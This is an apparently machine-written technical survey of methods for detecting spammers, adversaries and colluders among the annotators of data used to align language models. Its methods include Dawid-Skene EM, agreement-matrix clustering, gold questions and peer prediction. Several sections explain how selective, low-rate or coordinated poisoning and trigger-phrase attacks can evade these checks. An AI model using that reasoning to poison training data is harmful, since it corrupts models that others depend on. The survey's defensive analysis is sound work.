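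The score is a poor detector of adversaries, however, because squaring removes the sign. An annotator who inverts every label scores 1, the same as a perfect one. Raykar and Yu chose this deliberately, since EM can reverse such labels and their concern was spammers. A developer looking for sabotage should check α + β − 1 before squaring and investigate any clearly negative value, such as Carl's −0.4.

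Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm called SpEM. It starts from the assumption that every annotator is a spammer, estimates from the data how strong that assumption should be for each one, and removes those for whom it stays strong. In simulations with 5 good annotators and up to 100 spammers labelling 100 items, SpEM identified almost 90% of the spammers, while ordinary EM with a fixed cut-off identified about 40%. SpEM's advantage in label accuracy was smaller and disappeared when each annotator labelled only a few items.

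The MACE model of Hovy and colleagues describes spamming as something that an annotator does on some items and not on others. On each item, annotator j copies the true label with probability θ_j, their competence. Otherwise they spam, drawing a label from a personal set of probabilities ξ_j that stays the same for every item. For someone who always clicks the first option when spamming, ξ_j puts all its weight on that option. The probability of answer k when the truth is t is therefore

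(1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(k), plus θ_j if k = t.

An annotator with a competence of 0.6 who guesses evenly between "yes" and "no" the rest of the time is right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of cases. Hovy and colleagues fit the model with EM from 100 random starting points and keep the best result. They also tried a version that favours competence values near 0 or 1, assuming that people either do the task or don't bother. On three real datasets, the model's competence estimates followed annotators' true accuracy more closely than simple agreement did.

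Because the competence θ_j can't be negative, MACE assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to choose a label when it is correct as when it is wrong. It therefore can't represent Carl. The closest it can come is to give him a competence of zero, which treats him as a spammer and discards the information in his labels. Ignoring Carl may be enough for a developer who only wants to limit the damage. To tell an adversary from a spammer, the developer needs the full confusion matrix, or at least a one-coin model that allows accuracies below one half.

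### Weighting preference labels by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that, in ordinary practice, a pair of responses with a 3-to-2 vote usually has the same effect on the model as one with a 5-to-0 vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), changes both the labels and the weight of each pair.

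RGPO first converts every judgment to one of three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. It then uses EM to estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator and a probability for each true preference. RGPO drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix.

The second stage decides how much each remaining pair should count. It ignores tie votes and adds up the reliability scores on each side, giving a share P for one response and 1 − P for the other. The consistency of the pair is

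s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The final weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement.

Suppose that annotators with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 prefer the first response and one with a reliability of 0.5 prefers the second. Then P is 0.72 and s is about 0.15. With λ = 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.57, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an even split. The weighting therefore has a mild effect, since the most disputed pair still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

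This stage also handles adversaries worse than the first. EM treats an inverted label as evidence for the opposite response, but the consistency formula counts it as a vote for the response the adversary chose. The adversary's low reliability reduces the harm but does not reverse the vote.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. The second, drawn from HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but no annotator identities, so they treated each annotation's position in the record as if it were an annotator. They added RGPO to three training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For comparison, they ran the same methods with unweighted votes.

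Each score is a win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beats an older GPT-4 model's. With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across all combinations of model, dataset, training method and measure, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell slightly. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO, a training method that performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

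Most of the benefit came from the reliability estimates. Without them, the Llama model's Arena-Hard score was 42.5%, slightly below plain DPO, whereas removing only the consistency weights left it at 45.4%. Part of the gain may come from discarding doubtful pairs, because RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for unweighted voting. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a run that dropped the pairs annotators said they were least confident about, which scored 45.2%.

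The results support using RGPO to handle noisy labels, but they provide little evidence about whether it defends against poisoned data, because a triggered attack could leave scores on these benchmarks unchanged.

### Sparse overlap and swapped labels

All these estimates depend on how many items annotators have labelled in common. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the Dawid–Skene model is provably recoverable when at least three annotators have labelled enough of the same items and their confusion matrices meet some further conditions. Crowdsourced data often lacks this overlap because most workers do a few tasks and leave.

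Even when the true labels are known, an honest annotator who is right 70% of the time will get two or fewer out of five items right about one time in six. EM must also estimate the true labels, which adds uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found a tail of MultiPref annotators with reliability scores below 0.4 and traced it mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so a developer who dismissed everyone in that tail would mostly be dismissing newcomers.

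When annotators share only a few items, their scores also depend on who else labeled those items. Swanson and colleagues give the example of a good worker who looks questionable on agreement measures because three of the five workers who share items with them are unreliable. One of the weighting methods they tried, an algorithm by Karger and co-workers, tended to measure productivity rather than reliability, giving high scores to the few people who had done most of the work.

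Rare labels cause a similar problem. If only 2% of responses are harmful, an annotator who labels 200 responses will see about four harmful ones, too few to estimate how well the annotator recognises harm. In Raykar and Yu's simulations, majority voting seemed to perform better than both EM and SpEM when one label was rare.

A developer can reduce these problems by using the one-coin model, by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, or by waiting until each person has labelled enough shared items. Collecting more overlapping labels helps most, but it is also the most expensive option, since collecting three labels per item instead of one triples the price of annotation. If only a tenth of the items overlap, the developer can still estimate each person's reliability, but has only one label for each of the remaining items. If that label comes from someone with 80% accuracy, it has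 a 20% chance of being wrong, and the developer can't use the model to find out which labels are wrong.

Another ambiguity remains however much data the developer buys. If Anna, Ben and Carl have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their answers are exactly as probable as they would be if their accuracies were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and every true label were reversed. The developer therefore can't tell from the votes whether Anna is excellent and Carl is usually wrong, or Carl is decent and Anna inverts nearly everything. With K labels there are K! equivalent solutions, one for each way of renaming the labels.

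Developers resolve this ambiguity by making an assumption. They may start EM from the majority vote, assume that each annotator is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one, or rely on one annotator they know is better than chance. Starting from the majority vote works as long as honest annotators dominate the votes. If adversaries dominate, EM may converge to the reversed solution, which identifies the honest annotators as saboteurs. Items with known answers remove the ambiguity.

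### Selective lying and shared mistakes

The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator one confusion matrix for all items, but annotators know some subjects better than others, and some items are harder for everybody. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that estimate the difficulty of each item, which adds unknowns to the model. An adversary who lies only about a chosen topic is harder to deal with.

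An adversarial annotator might be right 90% of the time on most items but wrong 90% of the time on a target topic that makes up 5% of the work. Their overall accuracy is 86%, so the one-coin model gives their vote a weight of ln(0.86 / 0.14) = 1.82. Two honest annotators with accuracies of 70% have weights of 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. When the honest pair choose the right label on the target topic and the adversary chooses the wrong one, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 53%, whereas majority voting would choose the right label.

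Reliability weighting can therefore make a selective attack stronger, because an attacker who labels ordinary items accurately gets a high weight, which also applies to their false labels on the target topic. Estimating a separate confusion matrix for each topic would reveal the false labels. But the developer would have to divide the data in a way that isolates the target without knowing what it is, and an annotator with 1,000 labels would have only 50 on a topic of this size.

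Conditional independence fails when annotators make the same mistakes for the same reason. For example, annotators who went through the same training may share a misconception. If three annotators who are each 70% accurate always give identical answers, their shared answer is still right 70% of the time, but the model treats their labels as independent evidence and assigns that answer 93% confidence. An honest fourth annotator who disagrees is outvoted on that item and also gets a lower reliability score.

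One remedy is to group annotators whose answers are strongly correlated and estimate a single hidden answer for each group, so that repeated opinions are not counted as independent ones. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such methods beat the ordinary ones on simulated data with 80 annotators in four groups. Colluding annotators break the independence assumption on purpose, and detecting them requires examining more closely which annotators agree with each other.

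### Written responses

A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of possible answers, which instruction–response pairs lack. A developer can create one by asking several reviewers to accept or reject each pair. The Dawid–Skene model then estimates each reviewer's reliability and the probability that each pair is bad. A contributor's score is the average of that probability over all the pairs they wrote. Reviewing every pair three times would be expensive, and the score can reflect only faults that reviewers can see. If each slanted reply looks like an ordinary opinion when read alone, reliable reviewers will accept them all, and the model will assign the pairs a high probability of being good.

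## Finding coordinated adversaries in the pattern of agreement

Because the Dawid–Skene model treats annotators' errors as independent, colluders who always agree can end up with the scores of experts.

### How a few colluders outvote a crowd

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) proved that colluders can make majority voting get every item wrong, even if honest annotators never make mistakes. This happens when at most r honest annotators label each item and more than r colluders give the wrong label on every item. EM also gets every item wrong in this case if it starts from the majority vote.

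To win the vote on an item, colluders have to outnumber only the honest annotators who label it, not those in the whole crowd. If 100 honest annotators each label 50 of 1,000 items, and each item gets five honest labels, six colluders who label everything will win every vote, although they make up less than 6% of the annotators. If the developer let each account label only 50 items, the attacker would need 120 accounts to do the same damage.

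Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, simulated this kind of attack on four real datasets. They added colluders who labelled every item, all giving the same randomly chosen label for each, until colluders supplied half of all the labels. On a dataset with 164 workers and ten labels per item, that takes only ten colluders.

When the added workers coordinated their labels, accuracy fell substantially on all four datasets under majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model and GLAD, which also estimates how hard each item is. When the added workers chose their random labels independently, Dawid–Skene and GLAD lost little accuracy. Each added worker was right equally often in both simulations, so the coordination caused the extra loss.

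Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to labels from workers who label a large share of the items. This helped all three methods, but the simulated colluders labelled every item, so they were easy to target. Colluders who did a normal amount of work would probably keep most of their influence.

### The agreement matrix

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) looks for colluders in the agreement matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for every annotator, and each entry is the probability that two annotators give the same answer to an item. The developer estimates each probability from the items both annotators have labelled.

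The simplest case is a set of yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally common. Suppose each annotator has a single accuracy p, and define their skill as s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for someone who guesses. If honest annotators make mistakes independently, the correlation between any two annotators' answers is the product of their skills, as in a multiplication table, and their agreement rate is (1 + s₁s₂) / 2.

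Now two colluders join the annotators. They give the wrong answer on the same 30% of items and the right answer on the rest. The table shows the correlations.

| | Honest, 90% accurate | Honest, 80% accurate | Honest, 70% accurate | Colluder 1 | Colluder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% accurate | – | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Honest, 80% accurate | 0.48 | – | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Honest, 70% accurate | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | 0.16 | 0.16 |
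| Colluder 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – | 1.00 |
| Colluder 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.00 | – |

The colluders have the same correlations with honest people as the honest annotator who is 70% accurate. Only their correlation with each other reveals them, because it is 1 instead of the 0.16 that their skills predict.

Traganitis and Giannakis extend this to any number of labels, K, and to full confusion matrices. With f_t for the share of each true label and C_i for annotator i's confusion matrix, as before, two honest annotators i and j agree with probability

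agreement(i, j) = Σ_t f_t Σ_k C_i(t, k) × C_j(t, k).

The sum has K² terms, one for every combination of a true label and an answer. Each annotator can therefore be represented by a list of K² numbers, √f_t × C_i(t, k), and the agreement rate of two annotators is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their lists. In a crowd of 200, an honest annotator's column has 200 entries, but the annotator's own K² numbers determine how it differs from the other columns. The honest columns therefore lie in a space of at most K² dimensions, which is 4 for yes-or-no questions, 9 for three labels and 25 for a five-point scale.

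The same formula covers agreement between an honest annotator and an adversary, as long as the adversaries see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. It does not cover agreement between two adversaries, whose errors may depend on each other in any way, so the adversaries' columns don't have to fit in the same space as the honest annotators' columns.

### Separating the two groups

The method has five steps:

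1. Calculate the agreement rate of every pair of annotators who share items, and leave the other entries blank.
2. Split the matrix into a low-rank part L, whose columns need only a few dimensions, and a sparse part S, which is mostly zeros. The algorithm minimises ‖L‖* + λ Σ|S_ij| while requiring L + S to match every observed entry. The first term, the nuclear norm, is small when L has few dimensions, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. S absorbs isolated oddities and the diagonal of the matrix, where annotators "agree" with themselves.
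3. Try to write each column of L as a weighted combination of the other columns. Columns from the same low-dimensional space can be built from each other, so large weights link annotators who belong together. A clustering algorithm uses the weights to divide the annotators into two groups.
4. Use outside information to decide which group is honest.
5. Combine the adversarial group's answers into one label per item, and add these to the honest group's labels as if they came from a single extra annotator. A hundred colluders then have one vote between them.

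For the fourth step, Traganitis and Giannakis consider two ways to pick the honest group. The developer can pick the larger group, which works only if most annotators are honest, or the group that contains one trusted annotator, such as an employee who labelled some of the items. In principle, the second method works even when most annotators are adversaries, as long as there are more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels, and their confusion matrices are distinct. For preference labels on a five-point scale, that means at least 26 honest annotators.

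However, the trusted annotator only shows which group is honest. If the clustering has put honest annotators and colluders in the same group, knowing that one member is honest does not separate them.

### Tests with planted adversaries

In their main test, Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators and 5,000 items with three equally common labels. Each annotator labelled about a fifth of the items, so two annotators had about 200 items in common on average. The adversaries all gave the same wrong label on half of the items and the true label on the other half.

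As the share of adversaries grew, the accuracy of the ordinary Dawid–Skene model quickly dropped to 50%. The new method was the most accurate as long as adversaries were no more than half the crowd, and with one trusted annotator it did better than the other methods at most of the proportions tested. It identified the adversaries almost perfectly.

But these adversaries were easy to find because any two of them gave the same answer on every item they shared, which no pair of fallible honest annotators would do over 200 items. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore also simulated imitators, who coordinate on the corrupted items and make independent, honest-looking mistakes on the rest. The method still produced accurate labels when imitators corrupted half of the items, although it put some annotators in the wrong group when about 20% were adversaries. When 30% of annotators were imitators but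 they corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put every annotator in one group and detected no adversaries.

They also planted adversaries in six real datasets with 108 to 5,000 items, 39 to 269 annotators and two to five possible labels. The adversaries corrupted 90% of the items in one set of runs and 50% in another set, which used imitators. The method gave more accurate labels than the competing methods for most proportions of adversaries. These runs measured only the accuracy of the final labels, not how many adversaries the method detected.

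On some of the real datasets, accuracy dipped when only 10% of annotators were adversaries. Traganitis and Giannakis suggest that their clustering algorithm may perform poorly when groups differ greatly in size. This matters in practice because someone poisoning a language model would probably control a small share of the annotators and corrupt a small share of the items.

Each planted adversary also labelled about 30% of the items. In one dataset of 800 items, that was 240, while the average worker had labelled 49. This made the adversaries more harmful, but it also gave the method much more evidence about them than about most honest workers.

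### Why rare corruption goes unnoticed

Imitators who corrupt few items are hard to find because their answers correlate with honest annotators' answers almost as strongly as those correlate with each other. Two honest annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 on yes-or-no questions each have a skill of 0.6, so their answers have a correlation of 0.36. An attacker is just as accurate except on a chosen 2% of the items, where the attacker is always wrong. The attacker's overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784, which gives a skill of 0.568 and a correlation with each honest annotator of 0.568 × 0.6 = 0.341.

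The developer therefore has to notice a gap of 0.019. The standard error of a correlation ρ measured on n shared items is roughly √((1 − ρ²) / n). For 500 items, that is about 0.04, twice the gap. The two annotators would need to share about 9,400 items for the gap to equal two standard errors. Real annotators label far fewer. In a preference dataset used by *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), the average person answered about 180 questions, and the standard error for 180 shared items is 0.07.

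Comparing the attacker with many honest annotators at once reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. Even a developer who knew every true answer would need 2,500 of the attacker's labels to distinguish an accuracy of 78.4% from 80% by two standard errors. That difference would also be weak evidence of an attack, because some honest annotators are 78.4% accurate too, and their correlations with other honest annotators are exactly the same as the attacker's.

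Two attackers who corrupt the same items leave a clearer trace. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, study annotators who may collude perfectly, and their method is based on a formula for the agreement rate of two annotators with error rates e₁ and e₂:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂ + 2 × covariance.

The covariance measures whether two annotators tend to make mistakes on the same items. It is zero if either annotator is equally likely to be wrong on every item. If two attackers both corrupt the same 2% of items, each has an error rate of 0.216 and their covariance is 0.0125. They agree on 68.6% of items, compared with 66.1% if their errors were independent. The correlation is 0.373 instead of 0.323. It takes about 1,400 shared items for the difference to reach two standard errors.

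That is still a lot of overlap, and the developer doesn't know which pair to examine. Sixty annotators make 1,770 pairs, and with a cut-off of two standard errors, about 40 honest pairs would look suspicious by chance. A larger ring would be easier to find because every pair of its members shows the same excess agreement, but only if its members often label the same targeted items.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference annotation typically has no true label, because annotators can legitimately prefer different things. People with similar tastes will therefore agree with each other more than the model predicts, as colluders do.

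Suppose two honest annotators like long responses, and on 10% of the pairs this preference leads both to choose the response the developer considers worse. If they are 80% accurate on the rest, their answers have a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.19 if their errors were independent. This excess is more than four times that of the two attackers. The most obvious cluster in preference data is therefore more likely to be a group of people with similar tastes than a group of coordinated attackers, and a developer who finds one should read the items on which its members agree before accusing anyone.

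### What other methods assume and guarantee

Every method for finding colluders has to assume something about the honest annotators. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, designed a method for crowds in which most pairs of annotators share no items. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, allow most annotators to be dishonest if the requester, who commissioned the work, also rates some items. The table compares their assumptions with those of the other methods.

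| Method | Honest annotators needed | How they must behave | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traganitis and Giannakis | More than K², and either a majority or one who is known | Follow the Dawid–Skene model and beat chance | None proved |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At least two more than half | Have one error rate, below one half, for all items | Estimated error rates approach the true ones as overlap grows |
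| Ma and Olshevsky | About 84%, if pairs share items at random | Have one accuracy for all items | Recovers honest annotators' skills from exact correlations |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | A majority | Are either always right or guessing | Limits how many items adversaries can corrupt |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any fixed share, if the requester rates some items | Rank items roughly as the requester would, with independent errors | Selects items that are nearly as good on average as the best ones |

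Kleindessner and Awasthi show why so many methods need an honest majority. Their formula gives one equation for each pair of annotators, but every pair has an unknown covariance and every annotator an unknown error rate, so there are more unknowns than equations. If just over half of the annotators have a constant error rate below one half, all covariances that involve them are zero, and at most one solution fits. When exactly half are honest, two solutions can fit equally well, with the honest and adversarial halves swapped, and there is no way to tell from the votes alone which is correct.

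The guarantee requires a lot of data. If every measured agreement rate is within β of its true value, the estimated error rates are within a constant times β^(1/4) of the true ones. To halve this bound, β must be 16 times smaller, which takes about 256 times as many shared items.

**Sparse overlap.** Ma and Olshevsky treat the correlation between two annotators as the product of their skills, so dividing it by one annotator's skill gives an estimate of the other's. Their algorithm estimates an annotator's skill from each partner, meaning each annotator who labeled some of the same items. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats until the skills converge. Colluders can distort an honest annotator's estimated skill only if more than F of that annotator's partners are colluders.

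This works only if the network of shared items is well connected. Of any two separate groups in the network, at least one must have a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside that group. If the links are random, the method can tolerate roughly 16% adversaries even in a crowd of ten billion, and a larger share in a smaller crowd.

It performed better in practice than this guarantee. With planted adversaries, it was the most accurate of 13 methods on 16 of 17 real datasets, and on some of the largest it still worked when about half of the workers were corrupted. The exception was a dataset on which the ordinary workers did not seem reliable. Other methods did better on some datasets without planted adversaries, so using this one can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. The most damaging adversaries were wrong more often than right, coordinated closely and labelled items in common with many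 other workers.

Jagabathula and colleagues score annotators by the disputes they are involved in. In the simpler of their two algorithms, each side of a disputed item splits a penalty of 1 equally among its annotators, so those in the minority receive larger penalties. Colluders can exploit this by outnumbering honest annotators. In the earlier example with five honest labels and six colluders on every item, each honest annotator receives a penalty of 1/5 and each colluder 1/6, so the developer would remove the honest annotators.

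The other algorithm assigns the whole penalty to one annotator on each side and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible across the crowd. In the example, 1,000 penalties fall on 100 honest annotators, or 10 each, while another 1,000 fall on six colluders, or about 167 each. The colluders could get below 10 each only by using more than 100 accounts, and then honest annotators would no longer be the majority.

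On five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with the highest penalties raised the accuracy of six methods for combining labels by 9.8% on average. Nobody had planted adversaries in those datasets, so the gain may come mostly from removing careless workers and spammers.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that no method based only on the labels can stop every attack. If one honest annotator and one adversary label the same items, and the adversary reverses every answer, no one can tell from the labels who is honest. With randomly assigned items and r honest labels on each, k adversarial accounts that can see the honest answers can always spoil at least about k/(2r) items. For 100 accounts and five honest labels per item, that is ten items. Collecting more honest labels per item lowers this minimum but costs more.

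**Dishonest majority.** Steinhardt and colleagues study a crowd that rates the quality of items written by other people, a task similar to reviewing instruction–response pairs. A share α of the raters is reliable. The rest can collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

If a share α of the crowd is reliable, those raters should form a cluster of that size, because they roughly agree on which items are best. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, so if 30% of raters are reliable, there can be no more than three. The requester rates a few random items and trusts the cluster whose ratings best match their own. Without the requester's ratings, the problem would be unsolvable when α is below one half, because adversaries could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items.

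The number of ratings required is manageable for the requester but far too high for the raters. To select the best fraction β of the items with an average quality within ε of the ideal, each rater must provide on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, and the requester must provide on the order of log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²). If α is 0.3, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give about 740,000 ratings per rater and 840 for the requester, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. Steinhardt and colleagues say the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary.

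The guarantee is also a poor fit for poisoned data because it concerns average quality. If clean pairs score 1 and poisoned pairs score 0, a selection of 5,000 pairs could contain 500 poisoned ones and still be within 0.1 of the ideal. Attacks on instruction data have worked with far fewer. Tightening ε to 0.01 would lower the limit from 500 poisoned pairs to 50, but each rater would have to provide 10,000 times as many ratings.

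## Checking annotators with gold questions, repeated items and peer prediction

A developer can use gold questions to test annotators directly instead of inferring their reliability from one another's votes. The questions should look like ordinary work, so that an annotator who is careless elsewhere will be careless on them too.

### What gold questions can detect

An annotator who gets a share p of items wrong will fail at least one of g randomly chosen gold questions with probability

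1 − (1 − p)^g.

An annotator who flips one label in twenty (p = 0.05) has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 gold questions (g = 20). An honest annotator with a 5% error rate is just as likely to miss one, so a developer who dismissed people for a single miss would lose almost two thirds of such annotators.

One remedy is to tolerate a few misses. The table shows what happens if annotators pass with up to three misses out of 20.

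| Annotator | Items wrong | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 1.6% |
| Honest, but always wrong on a topic that makes up 2% of the work | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Honest, but flips a random tenth of the labels | 14% | 30% |
| Spammer choosing at random between two answers | 50% | 99.9% |

The test catches nearly every spammer but almost no one who misbehaves on a single topic. Twenty random gold questions have a 33% chance of including at least one on a topic of that size, and it would take 149 to raise the chance to 95%. A single wrong answer on the topic would still look like an ordinary mistake. The developer would need more than 500 gold questions per annotator to separate error rates of 5% and 6.9% by two standard errors.

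A developer who could guess which topic an annotator lies about would do much better. Suppose an annotator fails by missing three of five gold questions on the same topic. An honest annotator would fail about 0.1% of the time, and someone who always lies about that topic would fail every time. Covering 20 sensitive topics takes 100 gold questions per annotator, and about 2% of honest annotators would fail on at least one topic.

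Gold questions catch an attacker only if they cover the attacker's topic, so they miss an attack that uses a trigger phrase the questions do not contain. In the attack on human feedback that needed about 2,100 poisoned conversations, the annotator writes the trigger into the prompts, so they could still answer every gold question correctly. Annotators who recognise gold questions, or get the answers from other accounts, can also pass while neglecting the rest of their work.

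### Preferences without a right answer

Preference labels often have no true answer, so gold questions are harder to write for them, and an annotator who disagrees with an expert is not necessarily wrong.

*How Humans Help LLMs* measures how much this weakens expert checks. In its model, an annotator considers each pair properly with probability η, called the commitment level, and otherwise flips a coin. The annotator then agrees with the expert with probability

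(1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all pairs.

Here p is the probability that a committed annotator prefers the first response, and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 70% on every pair, c is only 0.16. A fully committed annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Separating the two annotators by two standard errors would take about 3,800 checked pairs.

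Real datasets also contain clearer pairs. The paper calculated the lowest error any expert-based test could achieve on four preference datasets. On three of them, even a test given the true preference probabilities needed 100 to 500 checked labels to reach a reasonable error. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, and a company that could afford to have experts check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

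The paper's alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which annotators label some pairs twice without being told. The two labels match with probability

(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2,

where δ allows for committed annotators who change their minds. With δ = 0.02, a fully committed annotator gives matching labels 99% of the time, compared with 89.2% for one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs. About 40 repeated pairs are enough to separate them, and the developer doesn't need an expert or a correct answer.

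The advantage depends on δ being small, and the paper's comparisons assume a range of values for it. δ may not be small for close calls, because annotators without a real preference, whom Ghafouri and colleagues believe to be common, could contradict themselves even when trying hard. Annotators who recognise a repeated pair can also remember their first choice.

Self-consistency monitoring detects randomness, so it misses anyone who follows a rule. An annotator who always picks the longer response, or a saboteur who always favours one company, gives the same answer twice. Someone who always clicks the first response also passes unless the developer swaps the order on the repeat. The paper says at the outset that it does not assume bad intentions, and it models poor work as a coin flip.

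### Choosing gold questions for preference data

Some preference pairs have a clear answer, and a developer can use those as gold questions. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the answer must be nearly certain, since otherwise a wrong answer may just be a different opinion. The question must also have the same format as the rest of the work, so that annotators can't spot the gold questions and make an effort only on those.

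Their procedure uses an existing reward model to estimate the probability P that people prefer the first response. It scores each pair's certainty as 2 × |P − ½| and selects the pairs with the highest scores, which human experts can then check. They recommend a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred. For the 10% of pairs it was most certain about, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets, so agreement there is weak evidence about human preferences.

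Choosing the clearest pairs as gold questions leaves the close ones untested, so an annotator who slants labels only where reasonable people disagree will never contradict a gold answer. If the reward model's own training data was poisoned, it may select gold answers that favour the attacker.

Liu and colleagues tested their questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid study participants. For each of nine pairs of responses, annotators judged which response was safer. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 annotators, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same gold questions with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the response to select.

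People who passed the disguised questions got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, compared with 81.1% for people who failed them. For the labelled questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised questions therefore seem to separate good annotators from worse ones more sharply, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7, but with so few people, chance alone could move that difference of about 4 points by about 5. People who failed the disguised questions still got four fifths of their other answers right, so failing was weak evidence of spamming.

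### Paying for accuracy

Gold questions and repeated items can also determine pay. Both papers model an annotator who weighs pay against effort when choosing how hard to work. The annotator is also risk-averse, preferring a certain $10 to an even chance of $0 or $20. The developer sees only the results of n checked items, and offers either a binary contract, which pays a fixed bonus to everyone above a pass mark, or a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average result.

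The papers measure how far the developer's payoff falls short of what it would be if the developer could observe effort directly. With a linear contract, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can achieve a faster rate. With a bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Checking 100 items instead of 25 therefore cuts the shortfall by a factor of 4 with a linear contract and about 2.4 with a bonus.

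The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort in response to it. As checks become more accurate, a hard-working annotator becomes almost certain to pass and can work a little less with little risk. Annotators therefore settle just above the pass mark, where they still sometimes miss the bonus by bad luck, and the developer has to pay them extra for bearing that risk. Earlier work found that the shortfall from a bonus shrinks exponentially, but it assumed that annotators choose from a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus because it gives the developer clearer control over annotators' effort.

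The quality of each check matters as well as the number. The relevant measure is its Fisher information, which describes how much one result reveals about the annotator's commitment level:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²),

with c replaced by 1 − δ for repeated items. In the example where people and experts prefer the first response 70% of the time, and with η = 0.9, a repeated item carries about 165 times as much information as an expert check. A linear contract based on expert checks would need 165 times as many of them to do equally well.

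These results describe how the shortfall shrinks as n grows, not how large it is in money. They also depend on annotators disliking risk. If annotators cared only about average pay, the developer could reach the ideal outcome by checking a single item.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores annotators by how much their answers reveal about other people's answers. It needs neither gold questions nor repeated items. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on a version called correlated agreement. (NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published their paper as *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*.)

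For yes-or-no questions, the rule compares an annotator with a partner who labelled some of the same items. The annotator gains a point if both gave the same answer to the same item, and loses a point if the annotator's answer to one item matches the partner's answer to a different item. The score is the average over many such comparisons. With more than two possible answers, a "match" is any pair of answers that occurs on the same item more often than expected by chance.

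Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and the partner, who is honest, is right 90% of the time. The table shows the expected scores.

| Annotator | Partner | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% accurate | Honest | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Always answers "harmless" | Honest | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Honest, but inverts every answer | Honest | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
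| Colluder | Colluder with the same random answers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty for matching on different items exposes the second annotator, who always answers "harmless". This annotator agrees with the partner 74% of the time, not far below the honest annotator's 82%, but agrees just as often when the items are different. Unlike Raykar and Yu's spammer score, this score also distinguishes an annotator who inverts every answer from a perfect one.

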